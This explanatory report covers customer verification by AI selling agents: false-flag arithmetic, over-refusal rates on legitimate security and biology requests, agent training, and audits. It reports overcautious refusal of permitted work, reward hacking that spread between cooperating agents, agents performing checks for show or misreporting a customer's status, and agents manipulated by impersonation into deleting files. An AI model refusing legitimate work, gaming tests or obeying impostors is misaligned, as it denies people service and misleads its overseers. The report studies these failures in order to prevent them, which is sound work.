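The seller can often store the result of a check instead of the evidence. Gopalakrishna's log records the rule an agent proved it had met, the time and the result, but not the private value. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later changes. The security company could similarly record that it found the right code on the hotel's site at 10:42.

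For verified customers, the company should keep names in a separate encrypted file that the selling agent cannot open. It could leave the identity documents with the issuer, but an issuer can also suffer a breach or go bankrupt, and it may hold records on many more people. Both companies should therefore delete old records automatically, so that fewer can be stolen in a breach or sold in a bankruptcy.

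## Weighing missed misuse against wrongly refused customers

A customer check can let through someone who means harm (a missed misuse) or turn away an honest customer (a false refusal). For the security company, a missed misuse might mean giving an intruder a report on a hotel's booking system, while a false refusal might leave a hotel with a weakness it was trying to fix. A stricter check usually reduces one error and increases the other. The right balance depends partly on how many customers are malicious, and intuition about it is unreliable when almost none are.

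### Why most flags are false

Suppose a seller receives 1,000,000 orders, of which 20 are malicious. An automatic screen catches 90% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A second check of the flagged orders then clears 95% of the honest ones and keeps 90% of the malicious ones flagged.

| Stage | Malicious orders flagged | Honest orders flagged | Share of flags that are right |
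|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 18 | About 10,000 | 0.18%, or one in 557 |
| After the second check | About 16 | About 500 | 3.1%, or one in 32 |

Nearly all of the first screen's flags are wrong, despite its apparent accuracy, because honest orders outnumber malicious ones by 50,000 to one. A seller that refused every order still flagged after the second check would turn away about 31 honest customers for each malicious one, and would still miss four of the 20 malicious orders.

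These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of agents' orders are malicious, but changing them shows that the false-flag rate matters more than the catch rate. If the first screen caught every malicious order instead of 90%, it would add two true flags but still raise 10,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest orders instead of 1%, only about 50 false flags would remain after the second check, and about a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct.

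Ten times as many malicious orders would raise that share by the same amount. A seller cannot control how many malicious orders it receives, but it can screen only the services that attract them, which is another reason to sort services into tiers.

The example also assumes that the second check uses new evidence, such as a code that appears on the hotel's website. A second language model that reads the same order may react to the same alarming words as the first screen and repeat many of its mistakes.

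### When a check costs more than the sale

At Hodge's average of about 26 cents per x402 payment, a one-dollar check costs nearly four times as much as the sale. A seller that checked all 1,000,000 orders would spend $1 million to earn $260,000. If it checked only the flagged orders, it would spend about $10,000, or one cent per order averaged over all orders. This works only if the first screen costs almost nothing.

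For services where the seller has to check every customer, a reusable credential can spread the cost. If a check costs *C*, each purchase costs *P*, and the seller can afford to spend a share *s* of its revenue on checking, the check pays off after *C* / (*s* × *P*) purchases. With a share of 5%, the results are:

| Cost of one check | Purchases needed at 26 cents | Scans needed at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
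| $1 | 77 | 40 |
| $5 | 385 | 200 |
| $20 | 1,539 | 800 |

A hotel that ordered a scan every night would cover the cost of a $1 check in under six weeks, but a $20 check would take more than two years. If several sellers accepted the same credential, purchases from all of them would count towards the cost of the check. A customer who buys once will never cover it, and so needs either a cheap test, such as the website code, or a reason to pay for the credential.

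### What banks' errors and costs suggest

Banks have screened far more customers than sellers of agent services have. *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (Irwin, 2026) uses the common estimate that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) puts the share at 90% to 95%. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group, which found that only 2% to 4% of alerts were serious.

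Sayari, Sanction Scanner and Irwin's employer all sell compliance products, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. But a survey of Nordic banks by the consultancy EY also found that false positives were a significant challenge, and the banks expected more alerts over the next two years.

Bank staff close most alerts without the customer noticing, so a 95% false-alert rate does not mean that banks refuse 19 honest customers for each criminal. A closed alert also does not prove that the customer was innocent. The comparison is more useful for estimating reviewers' workload. Everest Group's 2% to 4% is close to the 3.1% in the example, and at that rate a reviewer has to check about 30 orders to find one that matters.

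Estimates of the total cost are rough. Sayari attributes $206 billion worldwide to false positives, but LexisNexis Risk Solutions published the same figure in 2023 for all spending on financial-crime compliance, so false positives probably account for only part of it. In spring 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, was still planning to survey banks about their costs, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Surveys Banks on Hidden Costs of Fighting Money Laundering*.

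The benefits are even harder to measure. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. Nobody can measure criminal income precisely, and the comparison leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. The estimate still suggests that a large checking system can run for decades without good evidence that it is worth its cost.

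#### Dropping whole groups of customers

The penalties that Huang blames for banks dropping risky-looking customers can be large. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of banks providing cross-border services to other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Both low profits and fear of penalties contributed to the decline.

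In April 2026, the US regulator FinCEN (2026) proposed concentrating enforcement against banks on significant or systematic failures instead of technical ones. The proposal also aims to keep access to banking fair, but in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), Orrick doubts that it would change much about how financial institutions run their programmes.

In June 2026, Anthropic refused everyone access to its Claude Fable 5 model for a similar reason. Three days after the model's release, the US government restricted access to it under export controls. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that nobody could verify users' nationality in real time, so access stopped worldwide, and the controls lasted eighteen days. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders wanted the ban reversed, arguing that it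 deprived defenders of the model while a Chinese model took its place. A reliable way to identify customers might have prevented many of these refusals.

### How often AI models refuse harmless requests

If a selling agent runs on a language model, the model may refuse honest customers the seller would have served. The security company is especially likely to have this problem, because a request to defend a website can read much like a request to attack it.

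*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make a system more secure and 22.7% for requests to assess vulnerabilities. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

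The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The students may have mentioned authorisation more often when a task looked dangerous. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7% on the same tasks. But they rephrased requests that the models had already refused, and a second attempt at a refused request can only lower the rate, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

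A hotel's agent that volunteers "we are authorised" may make a refusal more likely. The security company should have ordinary software verify the website code and pass the result to the model as a fact, so the model does not have to judge the customer's claim.

Newer models have similar problems. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs, so an honest customer might be refused once and served the next time. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that the safeguards on its general models block most security work. Vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access.

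Refusal is sometimes correct. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes nine tests in which an agent is asked to look for possible weaknesses in real websites, including the parking-booking page of New York's JFK airport. Nobody has authorised the work, so a good agent should refuse, or at least find out more first.

#### Three studies of biology requests

Biology has better measurements because several research groups have tested models on both harmless and dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 questions by biology experts to 52 models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software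 on tasks adapted from published research and on invented tasks with a hidden hazard.

| Study | Harmless or routine requests refused | Riskier requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Under 2% by most models, 24% by the strictest | 6% to 96% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 0% to 92% | 0% to 100% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |

The categories are not equivalent. Some routine tasks in the Wintermute study could be misused, and the riskiest requests in the Weidener study still had a plausible research purpose, so refusing them was sometimes wrong.

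Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest models traded off refusing dangerous questions against answering harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions that the two strictest models refused were close to a dangerous topic. But refusing more dangerous questions does not always mean answering fewer harmless ones. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of dangerous questions, up from 45.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

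Refusing more requests does not always catch more misuse. In the Weidener study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless requests and all of the riskiest ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6% of the harmless requests but could not refuse more of the riskiest ones, because Opus 4.6 had already refused them all. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the riskiest. If those rates applied to the 1,000,000 orders, Opus 4.7 would catch about four more malicious orders than Grok but wrongly refuse about 736,000 more honest customers.

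Real orders would be less specialised than these requests, so the actual gap would differ. The comparison still shows why a seller should not choose a model by its refusal rate or by how many dangerous requests it catches.

Wintermute and colleagues found that most systems refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, which they attribute to filters that react to wording. One routine task, similar to antivenom work, could trigger a filter because it named a snake toxin. A hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file showed that it was a toxin. Models sometimes recognised more of the hazards when they could reason about them, but the evidence for this is limited because the filters blocked so many requests first.

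#### How quickly the rates change

AI companies keep adjusting their filters. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026, it announced a change that had reduced biology blocks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 made about 55% fewer blocks than version 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for security and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Fewer blocks should mean fewer false refusals, but these figures don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

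A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Yet *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused standard medical exam questions and routine descriptions of rare metabolic diseases at rates well above 5%. A seller should therefore measure false refusals separately for groups such as new customers, small businesses and buyers from particular countries.

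### Responses short of refusal

A seller that can only accept or refuse an order will make more costly mistakes than one with options in between. The security company has at least five:

| Response | What the security company could do | Burden on an honest customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request a code on the website | A few minutes if the customer controls the site | Some honest customers lack access |
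| Limit the service | Report that software is out of date without explaining how to exploit it | A less useful report | An intruder may need only the hint |
| Delay | Hold the report while it contacts the site's owner | Serious if an attack is under way | A patient intruder can wait |
| Deliver to a verified address | Email the report to the hotel's own domain | The hotel has to forward it to its maintenance firm | Someone may already control the mailbox |
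| Send to a person | Have an employee review the order | Waiting, and some loss of privacy | Staff time |

AI companies already use several of these responses. When Fable's filters block a biology or security request, a less capable model answers it instead, so the customer still gets some help. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity, and warns that this will occasionally affect legitimate defenders.

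Human review is practical only after quicker checks have removed most false flags. Reviewing all 10,018 flags from the first screen at ten minutes each would take one employee about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Reviewing the 516 that remain after the second check would take 86 hours.

Delay requires some planning because, as Hodge points out, agent payments have no built-in place for a hold or a review queue. The security company would have to pause before settling the payment. If the buyer's signature expired during the review, the buying agent would have to sign again.

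### When to serve, ask or refuse

A seller can compare these responses by estimating the average harm each would cause. Let *p* be the probability that an order is malicious, *H* the extra harm from serving a malicious customer, and *L* the loss from refusing an honest one. If the seller can only serve or refuse, it should refuse when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*.

*H* includes only the harm that the sale adds to the harm the customer could do without it, and *L* includes both the customer's loss and the seller's lost fee.

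Take an order that the first screen has flagged, so *p* is 0.18%. Suppose that refusing an honest hotel costs $20 in lost time and fees. Asking for more evidence costs $1 and works as well as the second check in the example, so it misses 10% of malicious customers and turns away 5% of honest ones. If a malicious customer could do $5,000 of extra harm, the expected cost of asking is about $0.90 for missed misuse, $1 for false refusals and $1 for the question, or $2.90 in total. The same calculation for other amounts of harm gives:

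| Extra harm from a malicious customer | Serve | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.90 | $2.09 | $20 | Serve |
| $5,000 | $9 | $2.90 | $20 | Ask |
| $1 million | $1,797 | $182 | $20 | Refuse |

With these inputs, asking is the cheapest response when the possible harm is between about $1,200 and $100,000. Below that range the seller should serve the customer, and above it should refuse unless the customer can offer much stronger evidence.

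The rule also applies to orders that the screen did not flag. Only two of the roughly 990,000 unflagged orders are malicious, so questioning all those customers would be wasteful for most services. It would be worthwhile if a single malicious order could do more than about $1.1 million of harm. This supports verifying every customer who wants a search for unknown weaknesses, however ordinary the order looks.

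A seller that considers only its own interests will decide differently. If the security company counted only the fifty-cent fee it loses by refusing, refusing would always cost less than asking a question, which costs $1, and the company would refuse every flagged order that could do more than about $280 of harm. Banks that drop whole groups of customers may be making a similar calculation. But a seller that expects no blame for the harm has no financial reason to refuse anyone.

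Estimating the inputs is the hardest part. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging each request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much risk the attack poses, how much the request helps defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex it is. A seller could use the first two to estimate the harm from missed misuse and the next two to estimate the harm from refusal. The frequency of legitimate requests also affects the probability that a given order is malicious.

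An intruder who learns how the screen works can lower its catch rate, so the seller should update its estimates. Dollar amounts are also a poor measure of deaths or other irreversible harm. Anthropic at first blocked nearly all biology requests because of the possibility of catastrophe, although it knew that many of them were harmless. A seller could similarly keep its requirements for verified services, regardless of the calculation's result.

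### Explaining refusals and hearing appeals

An honest customer who is wrongly refused can get the mistake corrected only if someone considers their appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. The recruiter appealed and received what looked like a form letter. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, reports failing an identity check after months without trouble, and says that support staff could neither explain the result nor override it. Both accounts are one-sided, but a seller could easily cause the same problem by automating both the refusal and the appeal.

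Buying agents need even clearer explanations than people do. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently after a refusal and report that it has finished the task. A hotel could then believe its site had passed a scan that never took place. The security company's refusal should therefore state in machine-readable form that no scan occurred, give a reference number and include an address where a person can appeal.

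A detailed explanation can also help an intruder. If the security company said it had refused an order because of the word "exploit", the intruder would delete the word and try again. But the company can safely explain that it needs to see a code on the website, because knowing this does not give the intruder access to the site. OpenAI likewise tells users of its cyber programme that they must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them. A reason is safe to share if it helps honest customers much more than dishonest ones.

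Even if the reasons for refusals are secret, an intruder can learn from the refusals by changing an order slightly until it passes. New wallets are free, so limiting attempts per wallet would not help much. The security company could limit attempts per website instead, but an intruder might then use up a hotel's attempts and lock the hotel out. Publishing the right code should therefore always restore access.

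Appeals over a basic scan need no staff, because the selling agent can look for the code again. For a weakness search, someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal, ideally within one working day. If the refusal was a mistake, the reviewer should also clear the red flag so it does not count against the customer's next order. Even if a tenth of the 500 wrongly refused customers appealed, the seller would have only 50 reviews per million orders.

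A low number of appeals would not prove that the check was accurate. A customer who is refused a fifty-cent scan may buy one elsewhere, and an agent may never tell its operator about the refusal. Test purchases by customers known to be honest would give a better estimate of how often the check wrongly refuses people.

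## Training a selling agent to carry out the checks

Once a seller has decided which customers to question and what evidence to accept, it needs an agent that will apply those decisions thousands of times a day. Some of this work should not depend on a language model, because a customer may be able to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

### What to leave to ordinary software

Ordinary software should handle every step that has a definite answer. At the security company, it would verify signatures, compare names with sanctions lists, look for the code on the website and apply the limits of each tier. The model would handle the steps that need judgement, such as asking what an order is for, comparing the answer with the rest of the order and sending doubtful cases to an employee.

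The model also should not be able to start a scan by itself. The security company could copy an arrangement from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In its default mode, the AI agent can draft a claim but has no tool for submitting it. The surrounding software submits the draft after the customer confirms the details. A selling agent could similarly prepare a scan, which the software would run only if the order had passed every check for its tier, so persuading the model would not be enough to start one.

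Such controls don't have to slow the agent down. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that compares agents' actions with formal versions of an airline's and a shop's rules. With 32 agents working at once on the airline tasks, the median check took less than a millisecond. Using a second language model to check actions can take much longer. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of one such design made simulations take 74% longer.

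Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that developers typically have a language model translate a written policy into formal rules without validating the result. If the translation left out the requirement for the owner's consent, the software would consistently enforce the wrong policy. A small seller probably has few enough rules for a person to read them all.

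Software also determines what the model can see. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a reservation when two matched the customer's name. When the search showed one reservation but gave the total as two, 36 older agents cancelled the visible one, or did the equivalent in other tasks, in 54% of runs. The rate was 20% when the search listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted without asking.

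Zhao and colleagues also prove that any agent will act equally often in two situations until it asks a question, if nothing it can look up distinguishes them. Training therefore cannot replace a request for new evidence when an honest firm and a dishonest one look the same.

### Why the model should not be the only gate

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it into selling goods at a substantial loss. Its results later improved. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributed this mostly to better tools and fixed procedures, such as making the agent research prices before quoting them.

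*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a more hostile test. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the request looked openly harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal an identity number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email.

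One researcher also impersonated an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. The agent noticed this in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher, because the researcher's permanent account ID had not changed. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name. The researcher then got the agent to delete its stored files and reassign administrative access.

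The security company's shared list of red flags would prevent this failure if software loaded a customer's entries at the start of each conversation, instead of relying on the model to look them up.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also let untrusted people use the agents' communication channels, against the software's security advice. The test is therefore a poor guide to a well-protected personal assistant, but it is more relevant to a selling agent, which has to deal with strangers.

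Even sending a case to a person may not help if the model describes it wrongly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated call in which an airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as "regular", but still described her as a Gold member in its summary for a human colleague. An employee reviewing an order for the security company should therefore see the software's check results next to the model's summary.

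### What models can already verify

The best direct evidence on AI customer checks comes from DNA orders. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, first released their study as a preprint in February and published it in July. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had five tasks:

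1. Confirm that the customer works at the institution they named.
2. Confirm that the institution does life-science work.
3. Confirm that the customer's email domain belongs to it.
4. Look for the customer and institution on sanctions and export-control lists.
5. Find earlier work related to the order.

For each of the first four, the screener had to raise a flag, raise no flag or report insufficient evidence. The researchers tested five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4 and two open-source models, GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2. They tested each model with web search alone and again with extra tools for searching scientific databases and the US list. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for comparison.

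| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro with all tools | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag decisions | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| All tests passed, including the quality of sources | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The difference in flag decisions is tiny, about two out of 164 (four for each of 41 customers). The cost difference is much larger, and $1.08 of the $1.18 pays for a person to review the model's report. That review would cost more than twice the price of a basic scan, but the security company could afford it for a weakness search.

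A trained agent's work would also need review. If one decision in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of customer files will contain at least one mistake. Acelas and colleagues recommend that a person decide whether to fill the order, but they did not test how well models would make that decision.

In a sample of 126 flag errors by models and people, about 40% were departures from the screening criteria, 26% were failures to find information that other screeners had found, and 21% were missing answers. The extra tools helped with sanctions screening, but models with these tools searched the web less and missed patents and news articles about customers in industry.

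A small test with a fabricated customer was more worrying, because checks have to catch dishonest customers. The customer's company had a name and web address very similar to those of a real Belgian firm. Eight of the ten combinations of model and tools failed to detect the fake, mostly because they found accurate information about the real firm and used it to clear the fake one. The test covered only this one case.

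The main results may overstate how well both people and models perform, because every customer had publications, patents or other public traces. The two human screeners knew the field but had no specific training for the task, and the person who graded the flag decisions could see who had made them. With so few profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more. All the models date from before November 2025, so current ones may do better.

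Acelas and colleagues excluded models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet because they often refused to screen customers, citing biosecurity. A seller should test whether its model will screen customers before relying on it to do so.

### How training could work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training a selling agent to check customers could work like this:

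1. The seller writes a policy that says what evidence each service requires and when to involve a person.
2. Developers create simulated buyers, each with a true purpose that the agent cannot see and some evidence that it could find.
3. The agent handles their orders, and a program scores both its decisions and the steps it took.
4. Training adjusts the model, and the developers repeat the process with new buyers.

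A small security company would probably not train a model itself. It could use the same simulated buyers to compare models and improve its written instructions, much as Acelas and colleagues revised theirs using ten practice profiles. A marketplace or model developer could spread the cost of training over many sellers.

#### One order with two possible purposes

Suppose a maintenance firm's agent orders a search for unknown weaknesses in a hotel's booking site. The software has verified the firm's identity and found the right code on the site. The policy also requires the selling agent to contact the hotel before starting the search.

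In half the simulations, the firm still works for the hotel. Its messages are clumsy machine translations, it gives a personal email address, and it wants the results tonight because the hotel thinks someone has broken in. In the other half, the hotel dismissed the firm last month but forgot to change the password. Here the firm writes perfect English and is in no hurry.

The agent earns 10 points for the right final decision. It loses 20 for refusing the honest firm and 100 for serving the dishonest one. It also loses 1 point for the delay when it contacts the hotel, 5 points if it fails to contact the hotel, and 8 points for using an employee's time. The table is based on the assumption that the hotel answers truthfully and the employee decides correctly.

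| What the selling agent does | Honest firm | Dismissed firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers without contacting the hotel | 5 | −105 | −50 |
| Refuses without contacting the hotel | −25 | 5 | −10 |
| Sends the order to an employee without contacting the hotel | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Contacts the hotel but delivers whatever it says | 9 | −101 | −46 |
| Contacts the hotel and acts on the answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

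The 5-point penalty for skipping a step matters because dishonest buyers are rare. Without it, an agent that never contacted the hotel would score 10 with every honest firm, while a careful agent would score 9. Skipping the check would then score higher on average whenever fewer than one firm in 110 was dishonest.

Some honest buyers in training should behave oddly, for example by writing awkward English. If only the dishonest buyers wrote that way, the agent could score well by judging their English. The dishonest buyers also have to leave some evidence for the agent to find. Otherwise its score depends on luck, and it may learn to rely on irrelevant details.

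#### What researchers have tried

Researchers have built several of the necessary parts. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained simulated customers to behave in 13 realistic but awkward ways, such as changing their requirements or refusing to clarify a request. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes difficult simulated users who keep their original, legitimate goal, which is close to what simulating the honest firm in the example requires.

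*IntentRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to ask what a user really wants before starting a research task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes scoring rules that penalise an agent for skipping security questions or accepting a false claim of authority. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests a simulated bank's telephone agent with callers who put pressure on its identity check.

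These projects mostly concern customers who are difficult, confused or pushy. Combining their methods to train a selling agent against buyers who hide a harmful purpose is still a proposal. The scores in the table are only illustrative.

### How training can go wrong

An agent may learn to perform checks for show. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, describes an agent that was rewarded for drawing information out of a cooperative simulated user. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user would like to provide anything else. This worked because the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, but a real buyer with something to hide would just say no.

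Scoring only the final result also misses skipped steps. In CXBench, seven models reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8% of the runs. This standard is strict, since one failed requirement fails the run. A language model judged some of the requirements. Scoring only the steps would be no better, because an agent that contacts the hotel and ignores its answer has still completed the required step. Training therefore has to include cases in which the hotel's answer should change the decision.

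*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that some agents acted without confirmation after training on difficult users. This is another reason to keep the final step in software.

#### Bias by language and country

In the DNA study, screening models wrongly failed to flag Chinese customers' email domains in 15% of checks, compared with under 5% for other regions. The models often accepted reputable researchers' personal email addresses, which they were supposed to flag under the criteria. Enforcing the rule more strictly would fix these errors but would burden Chinese researchers more than others. It may be better to accept other proof that the customer works at the institution.

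Acelas and colleagues also expect longer reviews for customers with little public information, including researchers in poorer countries. Developers can look for such biases by changing only a simulated buyer's language, name or country and comparing the agent's decisions. They should test honest and dishonest buyers separately, because an agent could be too strict with one group's honest customers and too lenient with another's dishonest ones.

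#### Buyers who learn the right answers

A buyer that finds an explanation the agent accepts can use it again or pass it on. Developers could make this harder by training the agent with simulated dishonest buyers that learn from being refused, so that the agent hears varied stories. Even so, the agent should give more weight to evidence the buyer cannot invent, such as the hotel's reply.

Requiring buyers to state specific facts can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues had users ask agents to delete or deactivate records that were not empty. When the search result showed that a record still had contents, older agents went ahead in 67% of runs if the user had not said whether it was empty, but in only 28% if the user had claimed it was. The false claim apparently gave the agents something to check.

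This did not work for every kind of claim. When users wrongly said that only one record matched their description, the rate at which agents acted on the first one they saw rose from 65% to 78%. A seller should therefore have its software check important claims against the records instead of relying on the model to do so.

### Whether agents keep checking when they work together

A busy seller may run many agents that share records, and an agent that checks customers properly when alone may stop doing so in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4%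 of agents that had seen only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

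Suppose one of the security company's agents accepts a website code from a folder where any visitor can upload files, and the order appears as "approved" in the shared log. Other agents might take this as permission to accept the same weak proof. The company could reduce the risk by starting a new session for each order and sharing red flags without showing how earlier customers passed. It should keep the full history for investigators in a file that the selling agents cannot read.

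Vaid's results may not transfer directly to customer checks. All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments began with a cheat Vaid had planted, and most used a single OpenAI model. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents can also neglect a check because each treats it as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this goal impossible to meet, so the agents had to choose between the two.

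With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice the danger and try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. On a second task, a news recommender, teams using the same model scored only 3 points lower on safety than single agents, and the three behaviours explained less of the gap. A seller therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or tests on a different task.

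The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. For one model, even this closed only part of the gap on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

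If the security company used separate agents to take orders, question customers, run scans and deliver reports, each might assume that another had contacted the hotel. The company should make one agent responsible for the customer check and give it the power to stop an order. The software should block the scan until that agent has recorded the hotel's answer.

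## Auditing whether the checks work

A security company can require its agent to record a hotel's answer before every search, but the agent might not follow the rule. An outsider can test this by posing as a customer and placing an order the agent should refuse.

### Why policies and certificates are weak evidence

A country can have strict written rules and lax practice. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compared countries' written rules on financial secrecy with how firms that set up companies responded to disguised customers. Firms in places with stricter rules tended to behave better, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in their behaviour. American firms did much worse than their country's laws would suggest. Britain's public register of company owners listed a Mr Jesus Christ, with "Heaven" as his country of residence,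 at a time when the register required no proof.

A certificate may show only that a company once passed a test. In 2022, DNA suppliers had to demonstrate their screening to join the main industry consortium, but *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, noted that they never had to do so again. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, later tests found poor screening at some suppliers that had vouched for themselves under the 2024 US framework.

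Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compares three ways to assess a DNA supplier:

| Method | What the assessor does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test | Gives the supplier a set of test cases and grades its answers | Shows whether the supplier is able to screen | The supplier knows it is a test |
| Records audit | Inspects systems, procedures and past decisions | Can cover everything, including cybersecurity | Depends on accurate records |
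| Stress test | Places orders through the normal channel under various customer profiles | Shows what the supplier does in practice | Convincing customers are hard to set up, and some orders may end in a report to the FBI |

This kind of stress test is a test purchase. It is the only one of the three methods that lets auditors directly observe how a seller treats a customer it believes is real.

### Global Shell Games

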